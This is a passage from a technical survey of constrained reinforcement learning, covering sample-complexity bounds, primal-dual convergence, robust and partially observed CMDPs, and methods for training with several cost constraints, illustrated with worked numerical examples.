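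The factor is S when there are more functions than states, because it then takes less data to estimate the transition probabilities accurately enough for any function. Earlier work on reward-free exploration did this with an amount of data that scales as S²A. With 1,000 states and five functions, min{d, S} is 5, whereas the analyses by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues and by Brantley and colleagues have an extra factor of S, which is 1,000. However, their bounds have one fewer factor of H.

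Comparisons across these papers also depend on how they measure error. Miryoosefi and Jin assume that the vector of all d functions has length at most 1 at every step. If each function can be as large as 1, the vector can have length √d. Scaling it down to length 1 while keeping the same accuracy for each function multiplies the sample size by another factor of d. On their scale, Miryoosefi and Jin list the sample size of Brantley and colleagues as proportional to d², although the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm in the original bound.

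The method also extends to infinitely many states if rewards, costs and transitions are all linear in k known features. It then needs about k³H⁶/ε² samples, and the number of functions affects only the logarithmic factors. Miryoosefi and Jin describe this as the first result of its kind for constrained problems with linear features.

Reward-free exploration suits a simulator much better than a real factory, because the learner seeks out unfamiliar states without regard to cost and may violate every limit while exploring. Miryoosefi and Jin acknowledge that they cannot bound the regret during learning, although an earlier method that needs a similar number of samples could.

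### Convergence rates for primal-dual methods

The performance difference lemma also made it possible to say how quickly a primal-dual method converges. Natural policy gradient is a version of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. When the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair, its update takes the simple form

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(η q_w(s, a)), with w = r − Σ_i λ_i c_i,

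where η is a step size. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The multipliers then rise or fall with the violations as usual.

Compare the policy in round k with an optimal policy π\*. By the lemma, the gap between their weighted values is an average of the advantages A_w(s, a), weighted by the occupancy measure of π\*. These weights are the same in every round. Within each state, the exponential update is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among A options, and its average loss compared with any fixed choice shrinks like √(log A / K) over K rounds. Averaging over states with fixed weights that sum to 1 preserves this rate, so the number of states never enters. With exact values and one cost, the average gap in the Lagrangian is at most

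((1 + Λ)/(1 − γ)) √(2 log A / K)

per step, where Λ is the upper limit on the multiplier. This form of the bound comes from Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. For γ = 0.9, three actions and Λ = 4, a million rounds bring it down to 0.07.

A bound on the Lagrangian combines reward and cost. The multiplier's updates give a second inequality, which bounds how much better any fixed multiplier would have done. Adding the two inequalities cancels the changing multipliers and leaves separate bounds on lost reward and on violation. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* shows that both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K. This holds even though the problem is nonconvex in the action probabilities, because the lemma compares any two policies exactly.

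A learner that has to estimate values from episodes needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes, down from 1/ε⁶ in a 2020 version of the work. With neural networks or other restricted policies, an additional error remains that depends on how well they can represent the right functions. The bounds apply to averages over all K rounds, so slack in one round can offset a violation in another.

For some of these methods, the bound grows faster than logarithmically with the number of costs. Zeng and colleagues update the policy, critics and multipliers after every transition of one long trajectory. Their bound on the average lost reward and violation is proportional to m² log K / K^(1/6), where m is the number of costs and K is the number of transitions. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of costs multiplies the number of samples needed to keep the same bound by 2¹², or 4,096.

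This is only an upper bound, so the true growth may be far smaller. The bound is probably loose in part because each multiplier has a separate cap, which makes the cap on their sum grow with m. Slater's condition already limits the sum of the optimal multipliers regardless of the number of costs, although the slack in that condition may shrink as constraints are added. Even so, the bound is a reason not to assume that adding cost functions has little effect just because one proof covers them all.

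### Partial observation in 2026

Zaccaria and colleagues extended the shared analysis to an agent that cannot see the state. A robot with a noisy camera, for example, may need its whole history of observations and actions to act well. Their method keeps only the last l + 1 observations and l actions, and treats each window as a state of an ordinary CMDP.

The approximation is good if old observations soon stop mattering. They assume that each new action and observation shrinks the disagreement between any two beliefs about the hidden state by a factor of at least 1 − κ. A version of the simulation lemma, stated once for reward and cost, then shows that the window changes either value by at most

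2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)

per step. With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and l = 10, the error is about 0.02.

In the experiment, an agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells and receives one of five observations at each step. Longer windows brought the agent closer to the optimum and reduced the violation, as the theory predicts, but they also require much more computation. With five observations and four actions, there are about 50 trillion windows when l = 10, so the tabular method is practical only when a much shorter window is enough.

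### Errors in costs and errors in reward

Reward and cost have been interchangeable up to this point, but their roles differ when an estimate is wrong. An error of 0.02 in the reward estimate changes the reported reward by that amount, whereas the same error in a cost estimate can make an unsafe policy look feasible.

Zaccaria and colleagues guard against this by tightening the threshold. If the window can change any value by δ, they plan with the threshold d − δ, so every policy that is feasible in the approximate model is feasible in reality. The optimal policy may now look infeasible by as much as 2δ, since its apparent cost may be δ too high and the threshold is δ lower. Each unit of threshold has a shadow price of at most 1/(ξ − 2δ), where ξ is the slack in Slater's condition and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best reward in the approximate model can therefore fall short of the true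 optimum by up to

δ + 2δ/(ξ − 2δ).

With δ = 0.02 and ξ = 0.2, this is 0.27, of which only 0.02 comes from the error in the reward.

Tightening the threshold is the right response for a policy about to go into use. A learner that is still exploring often does the opposite. In round k, Brantley and colleagues compute a bonus for each state-action pair,

b(s, a) = H √( 2 ln(8SAH(m + 1)k²/δ) / N(s, a) ),

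where N(s, a) is the number of visits so far (taken as 1 if there were none) and δ is again a probability of failure. They add the bonus to the estimated reward and subtract it from every estimated cost. Rarely tried actions then seem both more rewarding and cheaper than they probably are, so the learner tries them and finds out. A single two-sided error bound justifies the bonus for all m + 1 functions, but its sign depends on the function's role and on whether the designer wants to explore or to stay safe.

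HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also use optimism about costs to keep the estimated problem feasible. If the lowest achievable cost is exactly at the threshold, even a tiny overestimate leaves the linear program with no solution. Searching over all models that fit the data avoids this, because the true model is among them with high probability. Tightening the threshold works only if the problem has enough slack to absorb the error.

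### Different discount factors

The weighted reward is a single function only if the reward and all costs share a discount factor. Suppose the reward has discount factor γ_0 and the cost γ_1. In plain discounted sums, the weighted total is then

E[ Σ_t γ_0^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ (γ_1/γ_0)^t c(s_t, a_t) ) ],

so the price of the cost changes at every step. There are also two occupancy measures, one per discount factor, and a stationary policy can no longer match both measures of an arbitrary policy.

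If the delivery robot has only the limit of 1 on strain, with γ_0 = 0.9 for reward and γ_1 = 0.6 for strain, the best stationary policy still earns 5.25. But strain is discounted more heavily than reward, so a policy that postpones strain can earn more. The best policy takes the short cut at the first two steps, drives fast with probability 0.24 at the third, and always drives fast after that. It earns 5.75, although its strain is 4 at every step from the fourth on.

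This policy follows a deterministic stationary rule after some point, which is the form that *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* guarantees. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy when there is one cost to minimise and one constraint with a different discount factor.

The general problem is NP-hard if the policy must be stationary, as Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* states the result for N states and 2N − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors.

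The number 2N − 1 makes sense given the earlier construction, in which a cost of 1 for leaving the starting vertex must total 1/(1 − γ^N). With one discount factor, a randomised policy can reach this total by mixing short and long return trips. With 2N − 1 different discount factors, it can reach all the totals only if every return takes exactly N steps, because the expected discounted cost is a ratio of polynomials of limited degree. Such a policy cannot repeat a vertex before returning, since skipping the loop would give a shorter return. It therefore traces a Hamiltonian cycle, so finding a feasible stationary policy is as hard as finding such a cycle.

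The difficulty comes from requiring a stationary policy. If the policy may change with time, a larger linear program can use a separate variable for each state-action pair at each step up to some horizon. The reward and cost totals are all linear in these variables, even when their discount factors differ. The solution is approximate because it ignores the steps after the horizon, but with γ = 0.9, those after the hundredth carry less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight.

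### A separate worst case for each function

The shared analysis also requires that the reward and every cost be evaluated under the same dynamics. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and wants guarantees for the worst case in that set. The worst dynamics for the reward may differ from those for a cost. The worst-case value of a weighted sum then no longer equals the weighted sum of the worst-case values, and strong duality can fail.

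*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states, home and away. The agent earns 1 for each step at home and nothing when away. At home it can stay or try to leave, and leaving succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step away, it always returns. The constraint requires a minimum share of time away, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

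The numbers they print require half the time to be spent away. No policy can guarantee more than a ninth, so that version of the problem is infeasible. Their general formulas are correct, however, and show a gap if the requirement is lowered to 5 per cent. The reward is lowest when attempts to leave often succeed, and the time away is lowest when they rarely do. If the agent at home tries to leave with probability y, then

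guaranteed reward = 1/(1 + 0.375y) and guaranteed time away = 0.125y/(1 + 0.125y).

| Probability of trying to leave | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed time away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.864 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.111 |

The best stationary policy that meets the requirement tries to leave with probability 0.42 and guarantees a reward of 0.864. The lowest Lagrangian bound is 0.877, at a multiplier of about 2.45, so the duality gap is about 0.014.

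The gap arises because only stationary policies are allowed. A mixture policy that always tries to leave in 45 per cent of episodes and never does in the rest guarantees 5 per cent of its time away and a reward of 0.877, which equals the bound. In an ordinary CMDP, some stationary policy would have the same values. Here, a stationary policy must try to leave with probability 0.37 to match the mixture's reward under the reward's worst dynamics, but with probability 0.42 to match its time away under the other dynamics, so no single stationary policy does both. Whether there is a gap can therefore depend on which policies are permitted. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' remark that a 2024 paper proved strong duality for robust problems by considering a different policy space.

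Bossens chooses the dynamics that are worst for the whole Lagrangian, instead of using separate worst cases. With the multipliers fixed, there is again one function and one transition model, so the policy gradient theorem applies. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) builds on this and proves that the error shrinks like 1/T over T iterations with exact values, and like 1/T^(1/3) when the learner must estimate them. It assumes Slater's condition holds for every model in the set.

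A shared worst case makes the proofs easier but can hide a loss of reward. In the example, the lowest Lagrangian bound under a shared worst case is 0.95, because no single success probability both keeps the agent away from home and prevents it from leaving. Yet any stationary policy that guarantees the agent spends 5 per cent of its time away from home may earn as little as 0.864.

Ma and colleagues use no multipliers. In each round, their method estimates the worst-case value of every function. If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, the method improves the policy on that constraint alone. Otherwise it improves the policy on the reward, and it keeps the best policy so far that met all the constraints. They trained it on a small grid where every move succeeded and tested it where the agent could slip. It had learned a longer, safer path, while a similar method without the worst-case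 estimates took the shortest one. After T rounds, the lost reward is at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and more training does not reduce the second term.

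## 2021 to 2026: training with many costs at once

Proofs that hold for any cost function also hold for several at once, but training is harder with several costs. The same network parameters determine the reward and every cost, so each update can affect all of them. The deep-learning experiments of 2017 to 2020 mostly avoided this problem by using a single constraint. Later work with two to five costs found that learning a multiplier for each cost is often not enough.

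### How costs get in each other's way

Costs may be on very different scales. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot records nuisance in units a tenth the size, so the short cut has a cost of 50 and the limit is 10. The problem is unchanged, except that the optimal multiplier is 0.1 instead of 1. But with a step size of 0.1, a single round of taking the short cut raises the multiplier by 4 instead of 0.4, and the penalty on the short cut becomes 4 × 50 = 200 instead of 2. The penalty is a hundred times as large because both the increase in the multiplier and the cost it is multiplied by are ten times as large.

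*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls two costs redundant if their gradients point in nearly the same direction and conflicting if they point in nearly opposite directions. The designer sets the cut-offs on the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). In the paper's driving example, staying in lane and avoiding collisions are redundant, while staying in lane conflicts with keeping above a minimum speed. The gradients depend on the current policy, so two costs may conflict at one stage of training and not at another.

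For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Cost 1 falls fastest when the parameters move in the direction (2, 1), and cost 2 falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.6. For a small step, each cost falls in proportion to the inner product of the step with that cost's direction.

| Step | Fall in cost 1 | Fall in cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), for cost 1 only | 5 | −3 |
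| (−2, 1), for cost 2 only | −3 | 5 |
| (0, 2), the sum | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 4), the sum with multipliers 3 and 1 | 12 | −4 |

In the unweighted sum of the two directions, the first coordinates cancel, so both costs fall slowly. With multipliers of 3 and 1, cost 2 rises. If the two directions were exactly opposite, no small step could lower both costs.

Redundant costs, by contrast, give one cost extra weight in the update. Suppose the reward rises fastest in the direction (−3, 2). Adding the direction for cost 1, (2, 1), gives the step (−1, 3), which raises the reward by 9 and lowers the cost by 1. If the designer includes the same cost twice, the step becomes (1, 4), which raises the reward by only 5 and lowers the cost by 6.

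As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, neither problem changes the solution. For two identical costs, only the sum of the multipliers matters, so each can settle at half the usual value. During training, though, the same violation updates both multipliers, so their sum changes twice as fast as a single multiplier would. This is equivalent to doubling the multiplier's learning rate, and Stooke and colleagues had found that very high rates reduce the return.

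### Reducing one violated cost at a time

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020), short for constraint-rectified policy optimisation, removed the multipliers. It switches between reward and costs like the later method of Ma and colleagues, but uses ordinary estimates instead of worst-case ones. If every estimated cost is within its threshold plus a small tolerance, it takes one policy step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost over this limit and takes one step to lower it, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

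When training ends, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from the rounds in which it took a step to increase the reward. Each of these policies meets every limit to within the tolerance and the estimation error. By contrast, individual policies in an ordinary primal-dual average can break the limits by a wide margin.

In CRPO, the multipliers reappear as the number of steps on each cost per reward step. Suppose the delivery robot uses CRPO with exact values and small natural policy gradient steps of size η. A step on the reward multiplies the odds of driving fast rather than waiting by exp(6η), a step on strain by exp(−4η) and a step on nuisance by exp(−η). For the short cut, the factors are exp(5η), 1 and exp(−5η). The policy can only stay near the optimum if these factors cancel over time, which requires five strain steps and four nuisance steps for every four reward steps. This gives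 1.25 strain steps and 1 nuisance step per reward step, which match the robot's optimal multipliers. Only 4 updates in 13 improve the reward, and this share would be smaller if the optimal multipliers were larger.

CRPO reacts faster than a multiplier because it returns to maximising the reward as soon as the costs are back within their limits, whereas a large multiplier takes many rounds to shrink. It can also avoid sensitivity to the scale of the costs. Xu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation in their experiments, which sets the length of a step by how much the policy changes, so multiplying a cost by ten does not change the step.

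Conflicting costs still slow this method down. In the example with two parameters, a step for cost 1 raises cost 2 by 3, and a step for cost 2 then raises cost 1 by 3. After both steps, each cost has fallen by 2, the same as with the summed step, but the method has used two updates, and neither took the reward into account.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, the lost reward and every violation are at most of order 1/√T after T updates, and this rate does not depend on the number of costs. Each update needs about T steps of policy evaluation, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ evaluation steps in total. With neural networks, the bound on violation also shrinks like 1/√T, apart from an approximation error. Halving this part of the bound takes 4 times as many updates, compared with 16 times as many under the 1/T^(1/4) rate from an earlier analysis of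 a primal-dual method.

The experiments compared CRPO with the primal-dual method on two small control tasks, each with two costs. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole, with costs for entering certain areas and for tilting the pole too far. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings up to a target height, with costs for applying torque while either link swings in a prohibited direction. Over ten runs, CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. The primal-dual method eventually met the limits too, but it overshot and undershot them first and earned less reward, even with the best step size found for its multipliers. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one baseline and two easy tasks.

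### Normalised multipliers for game characters

If a required behaviour takes a long time to learn, its multiplier keeps growing, and the penalty may become so large that the reward hardly counts and each update changes the network too much. Roy and colleagues met this problem when training video-game characters, and solved it by making all the weights sum to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j)), and λ_0 = 1 − Σ_k λ_k.

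Here z_k rises while cost k is over its limit and falls otherwise, a_0 is a dummy variable, and λ_0 is the weight on the reward. Normalising limits the size of an update, but the weight on cost k relative to the reward, λ_k/λ_0 = exp(z_k − a_0), can still grow indefinitely. Roy and colleagues keep z_k at or above zero, so this ratio is at least exp(−a_0) even when a cost is far below its limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier could fall to zero.

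They tested this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps with an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million with a feasible one. Training remained stable with normalised multipliers, whereas with ordinary multipliers the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. The test used only one constraint, so it shows that normalisation can handle a multiplier that keeps growing, but not how it balances several costs.

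Their main experiment imposed five behavioural constraints in the arena where none of their 343 fixed-weight agents had succeeded with three. Each cost is either 0 or 1, so all five constraints share one scale, and replacing a cost c with 1 − c reverses the requirement. The agent learned to navigate under each constraint separately. With all five together, it met the constraints but failed completely at navigation, settling into a trivial behaviour that it could not improve without breaking a limit.

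Normalisation contributes to this failure. With five costs and a_0 = 0, the weight on the reward can't exceed 1/6, and it falls further whenever a limit is broken. Roy and colleagues therefore added a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The agent then learned to navigate and met all five limits. But success is a sparse signal, since an agent that never reaches the goal gets no feedback on how to get closer. Their best version uses a "bootstrap constraint", in which the weight on the main reward is the larger of λ_0 and the success constraint's multiplier. This made learning much faster.

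The method also worked on a larger map with uneven terrain and buildings, where an agent met four behavioural constraints and reached its goals after up to 50 million steps. The bootstrap constraint needs a clear definition of success and an achievable success rate. If the required rate is 99 per cent and the agent cannot reach it, the designer has added another constraint that cannot be satisfied.

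### Leaving out redundant and conflicting gradients

Yao and colleagues keep one multiplier per cost but change how the penalties enter the policy update. Their method, gradient shaping (GradS), does the following at each update with N costs:

1. Put the costs in random order and keep the first one's gradient.
2. Go through the rest, keeping a gradient only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any gradient already kept.
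3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random and multiply it by its multiplier and by the fraction of the N gradients that were kept.
4. Subtract the result from the reward's gradient and update the policy.

If the two costs from the earlier example count as conflicting under the chosen cut-off, GradS picks one of their gradients, (2, 1) or (−2, 1), at random and halves its length. Yao and colleagues argue that this randomness helps the policy escape points where summing the penalties would leave it stuck.

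They compared GradS with three other rules, adding each to four standard Lagrangian algorithms. One rule sums all the penalties, another picks one cost at random, and the third penalises only the cost that exceeds its threshold the most. Simulated robots earned reward for following a circle or reaching a goal. Tasks with two costs penalised high speed and either boundary crossing or collisions, which tend to be redundant. Tasks with three costs also penalised low speed, which tends to conflict with the high-speed cost. The table gives averages over the four algorithms for two of the tasks. It divides each cost by its threshold and shows the largest result, so a value above 1 is a violation.

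| Rule | Drone, two costs: reward | Worst cost | Car, three costs: reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum all penalties | 230 | 0.84 | 22 | 2.94 |
| One cost at random | 425 | 2.21 | 213 | 1.46 |
| Most violated cost only | 242 | 0.84 | 5 | 2.73 |
| GradS | 367 | 0.92 | 197 | 0.72 |

Summing the penalties kept the drone safe but made it too cautious when the costs were redundant, and left the car with little reward and costs far above the limit when they conflicted. GradS did well in both of these tasks, but on the two-cost tasks with a ball and a car, its worst cost averaged about 10 per cent over the limit.

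Yao and colleagues label the random rule "CRPO", but they changed CRPO to fit the Lagrangian framework. Their version can select any cost, even one within its limit, and keeps the reward in every update, so its large violations are not evidence against the original CRPO.

GradS may do better than summing partly because its penalties are smaller. With two identical costs and equal multipliers, summing gives twice the single-cost penalty, while GradS gives half of it. But the random rule also reduces the penalty, to the single-cost level, and it broke the limits much more often than GradS. Smaller penalties therefore do not explain why GradS kept the costs lower than the random rule did.

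A further test added more costs to the ball task. GradS performed about equally well as their number grew, while the other rules performed poorly. The added costs had speed limits and boundaries similar to the existing ones, so many of them were near-copies, which GradS is designed to discard. Ten unrelated costs would be a harder test. GradS also has to compute a separate gradient for each cost and compare every pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten costs.

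GradS's convergence theorem is weak. It bounds the average squared length of the shaped cost gradient by terms that include G² times the average number of gradients dropped, where G is the maximum length of any cost's gradient. A single gradient's squared length is already at most G² by assumption, so the bound adds little information once GradS drops one gradient per update on average.

### A step that improves every objective

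Instead of dropping conflicting gradients, an algorithm can look for a step that suits them all. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for problems with several rewards and several costs. Their method, CoMOGA, finds the smallest parameter change Δ such that

g_i · Δ ≥ ω_i e_i for every reward i, and V_k + b_k · Δ ≤ d_k for every cost k.

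Here g_i and b_k are the gradients of the rewards and costs, ω_i is the user's preference for reward i, and e_i is the largest gain in reward i possible with a step of the permitted length. CoMOGA then shortens Δ if it exceeds the permitted length. No reward falls, to the accuracy of the linear approximation.

Suppose (2, 1) and (−2, 1) are now the gradients of two rewards, with preferences 1 and 1/3. The weighted sum points in the direction (4, 4), which raises the first reward and lowers the second. CoMOGA's step points in the direction (1, 4). Its inner products with the two gradients are 6 and 2, so both rewards rise, in the 3 to 1 ratio of the preferences.

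If a policy breaks any limit, CoMOGA ignores the rewards and takes the smallest step that should satisfy all the cost limits together. If both costs in the earlier example were 1 above their limits, the step would be (0, 1), which lowers each by exactly 1. CRPO would have to alternate between the two costs. CoMOGA finds the step by solving a small quadratic program, so no multipliers carry over from one update to the next.

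Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of CoMOGA converges to a policy that no other feasible policy dominates, if the process is finite and Slater's condition holds. They do not dispute that linear scalarisation can find such policies in finite problems, but argue that with neural networks, following a weighted sum can end in a local optimum. In a toy problem with two objectives, CoMOGA reached the optimal set from every starting point, while the weighted sum missed it from some. CoMOGA also met the constraints in all of their robot tasks. Avoiding conflicts helped most with two-legged and humanoid robots, which easily get stuck in behaviours such as frequent falling. These results concern conflicts among rewards more than conflicts among costs, which CoMOGA handles only through the limits.

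### How sensitive is training to a single multiplier?

Even one multiplier is hard to set. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a EurIPS workshop paper, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents at many fixed values of the multiplier on four navigation tasks and plotted the resulting return and cost. The best value differed from task to task, and was lower for pushing a box, the hardest task, than for some easier ones. A multiplier learned by the ordinary update matched the best fixed one on two tasks and beat it on the other two.

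An expanded version in 2026 covers eight tasks, with at least two cost limits for each. For every task, Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents at each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, for 35 million steps per agent. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and with PID control. None of the three was always best, and changing only the limit could change which one was. In one task, the return rose steeply as the limit increased to about 20 and hardly at all after that. The slope of the return against the limit is the shadow price, so a test at a single limit evaluates an algorithm at only one shadow price.

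Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still break it in a particular run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Their comparison is less informative about PID control, because they tried only one setting, with no derivative term.

They also make the mistake that Szepesvári criticised, writing that training with the optimal multiplier held fixed is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. One of their results shows the practical risk. In a task where a robot follows a circle under a cost limit of 25, the fixed multiplier that should have met the limit gave an average cost of 4.75. Smoothing of the curves and variation between runs may explain part of this gap, but a jump in the best policy at the critical multiplier would have the same effect.

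*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID control with a controller that estimates the total disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary update and PID control are special cases of its rule, and it reduced oscillation in simulations. The controller is designed for a single cost, and the tasks in Spoor and colleagues' study also have only one, so neither study can show what happens when adjusting one multiplier pushes another cost over its limit.

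### A different multiplier in every state

A limit on expected total cost needs only one Lagrange multiplier, but a requirement that must hold in every state is a separate constraint for each state. Zhang and colleagues argue that using a single multiplier in the second case makes a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Their multiplier network, λ(x), outputs a separate value for each state x.

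Because such a network generalises, raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby. Later training can erase the penalty at a hazard the policy no longer visits, even though the hazard remains.

Let F(x) be a measure of future violations from state x that is zero or negative exactly when the policy stays safe from there on. Zhang and colleagues compute a target for each state,

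λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and train the network to match it by ordinary regression. The constant ρ also sets the size of a quadratic penalty in the policy's objective. Where a state violates its constraint, the policy faces a price of λ(x) + ρF(x), so the price rises before the network has been updated. This works like the proportional term in PID control.

One of their examples of F is the discounted number of unsafe steps, which is never negative. With that choice, the target can never be lower than the current multiplier, so this rule will not lower a penalty that the network wrongly assigns to a safe state. Their method achieved better safety and return than existing algorithms, but with only one constraint function.

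*EigenSafe* (2025) presents a method for estimating the probability that a system stays safe. In theory its multiplier should depend on the state and action, but the paper reports that a single number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. This is consistent with the objection from Zhang and colleagues, which is partly about lost reward, because a large enough penalty can keep a policy safe everywhere and still make it needlessly cautious in most places.

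### Changing the costs or limits after training

Obstacles move and budgets change, and retraining a policy each time takes a lot of computation. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, address changes in the cost function. Their method, SafeDSR, separates what the policy will encounter from what it costs. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features φ(s, a) and learns the expected discounted total of each feature, called the successor features M(s, a). If the reward and costs are weighted sums of the features, with weights w_r and w_i, then

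q_r(s, a) = w_r · M(s, a) and q_i(s, a) = w_i · M(s, a).

Suppose the features mark visits to two places, A and B. After the agent turns right, the expected discounted totals are 2 visits to A and 0.5 to B. If a hazard at A has a cost of 1 per visit, turning right has an expected cost of 2. If the hazard moves to B, the expected cost becomes 0.5, and the agent only has to relearn the weights. Adding another cost requires one more list of weights but no new predictions about the environment.

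The agent chooses the action with the highest q_r − Σ_i λ_i q_i and adjusts the multipliers after each episode, so a new cost still requires some further experience. M was also learned under the old policy, so it becomes less accurate as the agent changes its behaviour. In a simulated grid with a cost budget of 5, SafeDSR adapted within a few interactions when the hazards moved, and otherwise performed about as well as standard algorithms. The grid had only one cost, so this experiment did not test the saving from sharing M among many costs. Girstl and colleagues contrast their method with budgeted MDPs, which allow the cost limit to change without retraining but keep the cost function fixed.

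A multiplier that keeps changing during deployment can respond to a new limit, as in state augmentation. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to models that adapt to a new task from the episodes in their input, without changing their weights. The multiplier starts to adjust at deployment and stays between 0 and λ_max. The trained model is run with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, and λ_max is the largest value up to which it keeps more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return.

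This gave caps of 1 in a simple grid, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25 to 46 per cent of the cap and then declined slowly. The peak came within three episodes in the robot tasks and around the tenth episode in the grid. A very strict budget may need a higher multiplier than a cap chosen to protect the return allows. Each task has only one budget. A designer with several would have to choose a cap for each multiplier, and the return at one cap may depend on the other caps.

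## 2022 to 2026: obtaining a single policy to deploy

The guarantees for most primal-dual methods apply to the average of all the policies seen in training, but an operator usually wants to deploy just one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that engineers therefore tend to deploy the last iterate, which those guarantees do not cover.

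Some earlier methods that searched over the multipliers returned a single policy with a guarantee, but they had to solve an MDP for each set of multipliers they tried. From 2023, researchers proved similar guarantees for methods that update the policy and the multipliers together.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a learner runs T episodes and follows policy π_t in episode t. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy π\*, and its violation is the amount by which a cost exceeds its threshold. The usual, "weak" versions add up the differences with their signs:

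weak regret = Σ_t (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_t)) and weak violation of cost i = Σ_t (V_i(π_t) − d_i).

An unsafe policy can earn more than π\*, so it can make up for poor reward in other episodes. An overcautious policy can make up for violations. The "strong" versions count only the harmful differences:

strong regret = Σ_t max(0, V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_t)),
strong violation = the largest, over all costs i, of Σ_t max(0, V_i(π_t) − d_i).

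Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for past crashes by driving more carefully than necessary later.

The two measures can be far apart, as in the delivery robot example. There, the primal-dual method settled into a cycle of 20 rounds, in which the robot drove fast 5 times, took the short cut 3 times and waited 12 times.

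| Over one cycle | With cancellation | Without cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | 0 | 27 |
| Excess strain | 0 | 15 |
| Excess nuisance | 0 | 12 |

Each round of waiting loses 2.25 in reward, each fast round exceeds the strain limit by 3, and each short cut exceeds the nuisance limit by 4. After 1,000 rounds, the weak measures are still small, but the strong violation is about 750 and keeps growing at the same rate.

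If the strong measures grow more slowly than T, the learner's average harm per episode shrinks to zero. Efroni and colleagues achieved √T growth in 2020, but their algorithm solves a linear program over occupancy measures in every episode. In 2024, Müller and colleagues avoided the linear program with a policy-optimisation method whose bound grows like T^0.93. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average harm after a million episodes is 0.38 under the T^0.93 bound and 0.001 under the √T bound.

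Stradi and colleagues obtained a √T bound with policy optimisation, for any number of costs. Each multiplier λ_i is 0 if an optimistic estimate of cost i is within its threshold, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise. Here L is the length of an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which some policy meets every threshold. The designer has to know ρ in advance. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Slater's condition bounds the optimal multipliers by L/ρ, so the higher value is large enough for the penalty for a violation to outweigh the reward gained. Because the weighted reward changes abruptly when a multiplier switches between its two values, they update the policy with an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change every episode.

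A strong bound also restricts how many individual policies can violate a constraint by a large margin. If the strong violation is at most 10√T, then after a million episodes at most a tenth of the policies can exceed a given limit by more than 0.1. A policy drawn at random from training is therefore probably acceptable, but the last policy may still exceed the limit by more than 0.1. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats last-iterate convergence as a separate goal.

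### Why the policy circles the solution

Szepesvári's two-action simulation is simple enough to follow the updates on a graph. If x is the probability of the action that loses reward, which must be at least 1/2, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = (x − 1/2)(λ − 1) − 1/2,

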